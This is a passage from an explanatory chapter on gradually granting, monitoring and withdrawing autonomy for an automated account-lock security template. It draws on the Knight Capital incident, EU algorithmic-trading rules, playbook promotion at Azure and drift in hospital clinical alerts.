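Finally, the engineer has to decide what happens when nobody answers. In automated runs, *Jev-Guard* treats "ask" as "block", which makes sense for deleting a database. For a possible theft, the better default depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Under the thresholds worked out earlier, the executor should lock an ordinary employee's account overnight even on weak evidence, but lock a service account only if an intrusion is at least 50% likely.

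## Granting, monitoring and withdrawing autonomy

A gate controls one action at a time. Someone must also decide whether the account-lock template may act on live accounts, and when that permission ends. The template has passed a solver's checks, a replay and a rehearsal, but it has not yet locked a real employee's account, so the engineer has good reason to release it gradually.

### A small share of cases first

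Suppose the company gets 1,000 alerts a month and the template would lock about 20 accounts. The engineer could let the template act on 5% of alerts while the analyst handles the rest. It is better to choose that 5% at random, because the analyst may pick the easy cases. The engineer should randomize by employee rather than by alert, or the same person might get an automatic lock on Monday and a phone call on Tuesday.

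A 5% share limits the damage but produces only about one lock a month. A fault that affects every lock would show up quickly, but one that affects a tenth of them might not appear for a year. The engineer can learn faster by giving the template a large share of the harmless steps, such as searching the travel system, and a small share of the locks.

Lenny Zeltser's guide *The Security Autonomy Matrix* sets a separate level of permission for each kind of action.

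| Level | Who does what | In the account lock |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person does all the work | The analyst investigates and locks |
| Advisory | The AI recommends and a person acts | The template drafts a verdict |
| Supervised | The AI acts once a person approves | The analyst approves each lock |
| Conditional | The AI acts within limits and a person handles exceptions | The template locks ordinary accounts and asks about the others |
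| Independent | The AI acts and a person audits afterwards | The analyst reviews the week's locks on Friday |

Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the biggest increase in authority, because the AI no longer needs approval for each action. The guide sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. Disabling an account counts as writing, since the agent can restore it. Ending a running process counts as deleting. Closing a mail session arguably does too, and the employee might lose an unsent draft.

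An organisation can often allow an agent more autonomy by making its actions easier to undo. In a summary for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser gives the example of an agent that quarantines phishing emails instead of deleting them, so that an administrator can restore a legitimate message removed by mistake. Similarly, the account-lock template could start by making the user log in again with a second form of identification, and only later get permission to lock the account.

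A cap on the number of actions limits the harm a fault can do before anyone notices. If the travel system fails and the template treats every traveller as suspicious, a cap of five account locks an hour might leave five people locked out after the first hour instead of 60. But a real attack on 30 accounts would also reach the cap. The template should therefore call the analyst when it reaches the cap, and the analyst needs a quick way to raise it.

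The engineer also needs to be able to undo the template's locks. For this, the executor must have recorded which accounts it locked and their previous states, because unlocking every account would also release those the analyst had locked for other reasons. Restoring the previous version of the template is a separate operation and can make things worse.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a software release that succeeded on only seven of eight servers. This account comes from a settlement order by the US securities regulator, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

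The software was a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had made Power Peg stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and didn't retest Power Peg.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

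| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician misses one of the eight, and nobody checks. |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | A system starts sending emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff receive 97 of them before trading opens and don't act on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | Trading opens. Seven servers work correctly. On the eighth, the flag switches on Power Peg, which sends orders without stopping. |
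| Over about 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven good servers, and those start running Power Peg too. |

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and about $3.15 billion in unintended short sales. It lost roughly $10 million a minute while the fault lasted, and later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC.

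Knight had released the code in stages, as good practice recommends, but the exchange's programme hadn't started, so presumably nobody could see the new code handle these orders during the rollout. The attempted rollback restored a function that nobody had tested since 2005. Disconnecting the router would have been safer, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do so.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. It also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop anything. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a screen that didn't display the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy.

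To avoid leaving one machine on an outdated template, the security team could have each machine report which version it is running, and set the workflow engine to start only if they all match. The engineer should rehearse the rollback as well as the release. In an emergency, though, it is usually safer to stop the template and send its alerts to the analyst than to restore an older version that may no longer work with the surrounding systems.

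### What European trading rules require

European rules now require many of the controls Knight lacked. The UK kept the EU's regulation on automated trading after leaving the EU, and its financial regulator, the FCA, publishes the British version as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

| Stage | What a trading firm must do | Equivalent for the account lock |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test away from live trading | Use a staging copy |
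| Before release | Have a designated person authorise the release | The head of security signs it off |
| Before release | Set limits on orders, positions, instruments and venues | Cap the number of locks and the departments covered |
| Before a material change | Have a designated person review it | A second engineer reads the new rule |
| In use | Be able to cancel every unexecuted order at once | One switch cancels all pending locks |
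| In use | Disable the system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person restarts it | The template stops at its cap until the analyst restarts it |
| In use | Have both the trader and independent risk staff monitor it in real time | Someone outside the engineer's team also watches the locks |

The firm must also be able to shut its system down without disrupting the market. The account lock needs the same precaution, because an executor that stops halfway may leave an account locked while a thief's session is still open. The firm must test its systems every year at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months.

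The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, added non-binding guidance in February 2026. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats a change as material if it may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk. Firms should consider retesting after they replace a data feed, retrain a model, change a threshold or extend an algorithm to new markets. ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if an engineer lowered the lock threshold by one percentage point a month, no single change might seem to need review, but the threshold would fall from 20% to 10% in ten months.

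When an algorithm splits an order, ESMA expects the firm to check the running total against the original order, because a loop like the one in Knight's router can keep sending small orders that are each within the limits. ESMA's briefing also distinguishes a *hard block*, which a trader can't override, from a *soft block*, which warns the trader at a lower limit and should take some effort to dismiss. A template could warn the analyst after three locks in an hour and stop after five.

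By the time of a 2024 review, most firms had adopted checks on outgoing orders, but their practices often differed and weren't always robust. ESMA wrote the guidance after that review, which followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets.

### From an agent's runs to ordinary code

A trading firm authorises each release separately. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft's Azure cloud network that gives templates more or less autonomy as their track records change. An agent's successful runs first become a template. After more successful runs, the template becomes a hybrid of fixed steps and a language model, and it may eventually become ordinary code.

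| Type | How it runs | Tokens per run | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-run | An agent investigates within set bounds, and a person approves any change it makes | 10,000 to 50,000 | About 50% |
| Hybrid | The steps are fixed, and a model only interprets, classifies or summarises | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 90% |
| Deterministic | Ordinary code does everything | 0 | 100% |

(Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and more of them cost more.)

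If the account lock had started this way, an agent would have investigated the first suspicious logins itself and paused before each lock. After a verified success, the software turns the trace into a template. It puts the tool calls in order, infers the conditions that led the agent to choose each branch, and marks where a person gave approval. It also replaces details such as the account name with placeholders.

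Each promotion has default requirements. In the promotion to a hybrid, a fixed rule replaces any step where the model always gives the same classification. If the model's reasoning for a step varies but the outcome doesn't, the model gets a short prompt for that step alone. In the final promotion, rules replace the remaining model steps if their answers come from a fixed list or someone can express the decision as a rule.

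| To become a hybrid | To become deterministic |
|---|---|
| At least 10 successful runs | At least 50 successful hybrid runs |
| The same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs | Model classifications at least 99% consistent |
| No safety violations and no recent human override | Rules that cover all the variation seen in the inputs |
| Passes tests generated from successful runs | Passes the full set of tests without the model |
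| | A person reviews the logic |

The permission belongs to a particular playbook and type of action, so installing a more capable model doesn't earn any extra autonomy.

The system automatically demotes a playbook that fails to run, violates a safety rule or fails a test. One deterministic playbook broke when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The system demoted it to a hybrid so that a model could read the new format, then promoted it again after a series of clean runs.

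Over eight months, the share of runs that were deterministic rose from zero to about 45%, with about 30% hybrid and 25% agent-run. The cost per incident fell by more than 70%. The number of incidents roughly doubled, so the total cost must have fallen by about 40%. The new mix of runs is enough to explain the lower cost per incident. Taking the middle of each range, the average number of tokens is

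$$0.45 \times 0 + 0.30 \times 3{,}000 + 0.25 \times 30{,}000 = 8{,}400$$

This is 72% below the 30,000 tokens of an average agent run.

The effect on safety is less clear. Malik repeats the success and error rates from *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* and adds that customers saw no effect. But the results come from one organisation, with no controlled comparison, and the playbooks that became deterministic probably handled the easier, more repetitive incidents.

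Malik argues that each promotion preserves or improves safety, because fixed code is easier to reproduce and to check in advance. Fixed code does have these advantages, but Robodebt's formula was also reproducible and still calculated debts wrongly. At the first promotion, the main control on harmful actions also changes from human approval to a check that each command has the right format. That check would reject a malformed account number but allow a command to lock the payroll clerk's account.

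### How much ten clean runs prove

A playbook that has run ten times without failing could still have a failure rate of up to 26%, and after fifty such runs the rate could still be up to 6%, using the same 95% bound as for a failure-free trial. The thresholds can also be judged by how often a flawed playbook would pass them.

| True failure rate | Chance of 10 clean runs | Chance of 50 clean runs |
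|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 11% | Almost zero |

If 200 playbooks each fail 5% of the time, about 120 of them will complete their first ten runs without a failure. The decision to grant autonomy therefore has to depend largely on the other requirements, some of which are weaker than they look. An agent that makes the same mistake every time meets the requirement for a consistent sequence. Tests generated from successful runs can't include a payroll day if none of those runs took place on one. The absence of human overrides is reassuring only if people were reading the approval prompts.

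The requirement for 99% consistency is stricter. With one classification per run, a single disagreement in 50 runs gives 98%, so the playbook would need at least 100 runs in total to reach 99%. But a model can be consistently wrong, so the best protection against a missing exception is the person who reviews the final logic. That person needs the analyst's interview notes as well as the code.

Malik acknowledges that a playbook can be promoted too early if there have been too few cases, and relies partly on demotion to correct this. Demotion works when a failure is visible, as it was when the code couldn't read the output after the firmware update. If the update had swapped two columns instead, the code might have read the wrong values and kept running.

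### The alert that slowly stopped

*Drift* is the growing mismatch between a template that stays the same and surroundings that change. Some of the best-documented cases are in hospitals. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four faults in the alerts that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston showed its doctors.

One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the alert still looked for 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so the alert kept working for them and appeared less often only as new patients replaced them. A researcher discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed during a demonstration.

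To estimate how many alerts were missing, Wright and colleagues fitted an equation to the periods when the alert had worked:

$$\text{expected alerts on day } t = a + bt + cw_t$$

Here $b$ represents the gradual growth in alerts, and $w_t$ is 1 on weekdays and 0 at weekends. The equation predicted 33,293 alerts during the fault, but the system produced only 23,519, so about 9,774 were missing. The team then plotted the daily count for all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns.

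| Alert | What changed | Estimated effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests | The drug's code | 9,774 missing | Over three years |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions, apparently by accident | 176,708 missing | 850 days |
| All reminders | An upgrade meant to tidy the code | 859,182 extra | A few days |
| Drugs to prevent clots | A drug classification service failed after a restart | 69,592 extra | 19 days |

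Someone had accidentally added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status to the lead alert. Nobody had filled in which values to accept, so both conditions were always false and the alert never fired. The manual change log had no entry for the edit, and the automatic log didn't work properly. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had been.

Users complained almost immediately about the two faults that produced extra alerts, one of which suggested a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. The missing alerts went unnoticed for years. An alert can fire several times for the same patient, so the totals overstate how many patients these faults affected, and the study doesn't establish whether any of them was harmed.

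Such faults seem to be common elsewhere. Of 29 hospital information chiefs who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 had experienced at least one. Twenty-four had learned of faults from users, but only six from reports on how the alerts were performing. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later reported similar patterns across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, including false and missing alerts.

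The account-lock template could drift in similar ways.

| What changes | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's output | The travel system starts writing the day before the month | The template misreads 3 April as 4 March and finds no trip |
| A code | The directory renames "service account" to "workload" | The template treats the backup program as an employee |
| The language model | The new model answers "unclear" more often | The analyst gets more questions |
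| The company's aims | Management now prefers late salaries to any risk of theft | The payroll exception protects the wrong thing |

None of these necessarily produces an error message. The change in aims might not affect the number of locks, so only a person could notice it.

### What to monitor

For a rule that fires often, the number of firings is a good early warning. If the rule would normally fire $\lambda$ times in some period, and the firings are independent, the chance that it doesn't fire at all is

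$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda}$$

When $\lambda$ is 3, the probability of no firings is 5%, so silence becomes suspicious once the rule should have fired about three times. That takes four or five days for a template that locks 20 accounts a month, three months for a rule about service accounts that fires once a month, and three years for an exception that applies once a year.

Rules that rarely fire therefore need test cases. Every morning, the engineer could use dummy accounts to send the live template an invented login for each rule, then check the response. Daily checks with a test patient would have exposed the lead alert's fault within a day. Wright and colleagues recommend testing existing rules as well as new ones in the live system after any related change or major upgrade.

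Other measures need more interpretation.

| Measure | What a rise may mean | What a fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed locks that the analyst rejects | The template no longer fits | It fits better, or the analyst has stopped reading |
| Locks that the help desk reverses | More wrongful locks | Fewer wrongful locks, or employees have found a way round them |
| Missing or "unclear" answers | A tool or model has changed | The tool has improved, or the template now treats missing answers as "no" |
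| Thefts discovered in accounts left open | The template is missing more thefts | There are fewer thefts, or people have stopped looking |

In healthcare, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) treats clinicians' overrides as varied and dependent on the setting. The engineer should therefore ask the analyst why they rejected a lock before changing the rule. The last measure depends on people looking for missed thefts, so the analyst should regularly check a random sample of the alerts the template closed.

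### When the permission ends

Many organisations have no written record of what they have allowed their AI to do. In a 2026 SANS survey that Zeltser cites, 41% used generative AI for security work under a strict policy, and 39% used it informally with no policy. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* has a row for each workflow, which records five decisions. The row for the account lock might contain the following.

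| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Independent for reading alerts and chat, Conditional for locking ordinary accounts, Supervised for service accounts |
| Accountable person | The head of security operations |
| Gate | The analyst approves any lock on a service account or on the only person who can release today's salaries |
| Residual risk | A traveller may lose access overnight, and the help desk can restore it |
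| Re-evaluation trigger | Two wrongful locks in a quarter, a new language model, or a change to the directory or travel system. Expires on 31 March 2027 |

The row has no effect until someone enforces it, through the executor's permissions or a manual check.

A trigger of two wrongful locks in a quarter resembles Zeltser's own example, two legitimate emails removed in a quarter. Such a trigger is simple but doesn't account for how many actions the agent takes. Two mistakes in 20 removals are much worse than two in 20,000. The trigger can also be met by chance, since an agent that averages one mistake a quarter will make two or more in about 26% of quarters ($1 - 2/e$), even if nothing about it has changed. That rate of false alarms is acceptable if the trigger starts a review, but less so if it switches the agent off.

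A change of model should prompt a new decision about the agent's autonomy, because the earlier decision was based on the old model. This applies mainly to hybrid playbooks, since deterministic ones have no model to replace. An incident should also prompt a review of other templates. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and its much larger loss came ten months later.

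The expiry date covers changes that don't trigger an alarm, such as a change in how management views late salaries. If nobody renews the permission, the template should go back to asking for approval. If the permission expires at 2 a.m., a thief could remain in an account until the analyst arrives, so it is better to set the expiry for a weekday morning and warn the accountable person a few weeks before.

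A review of only the past year's figures can still miss drift. In November 2010, a year after the code changed, the thyroid alert's firing rate would have looked normal, because no patient with the new code had yet taken the drug for a year. A test patient with the new code and more than a year on the drug would have revealed the fault on the day of the change. The engineer should rerun the tests with current data and interview the analyst again before renewing the account lock. By then, a second clerk may be able to release the salaries, or the first may have moved to another job, and the template's records might not show either change.
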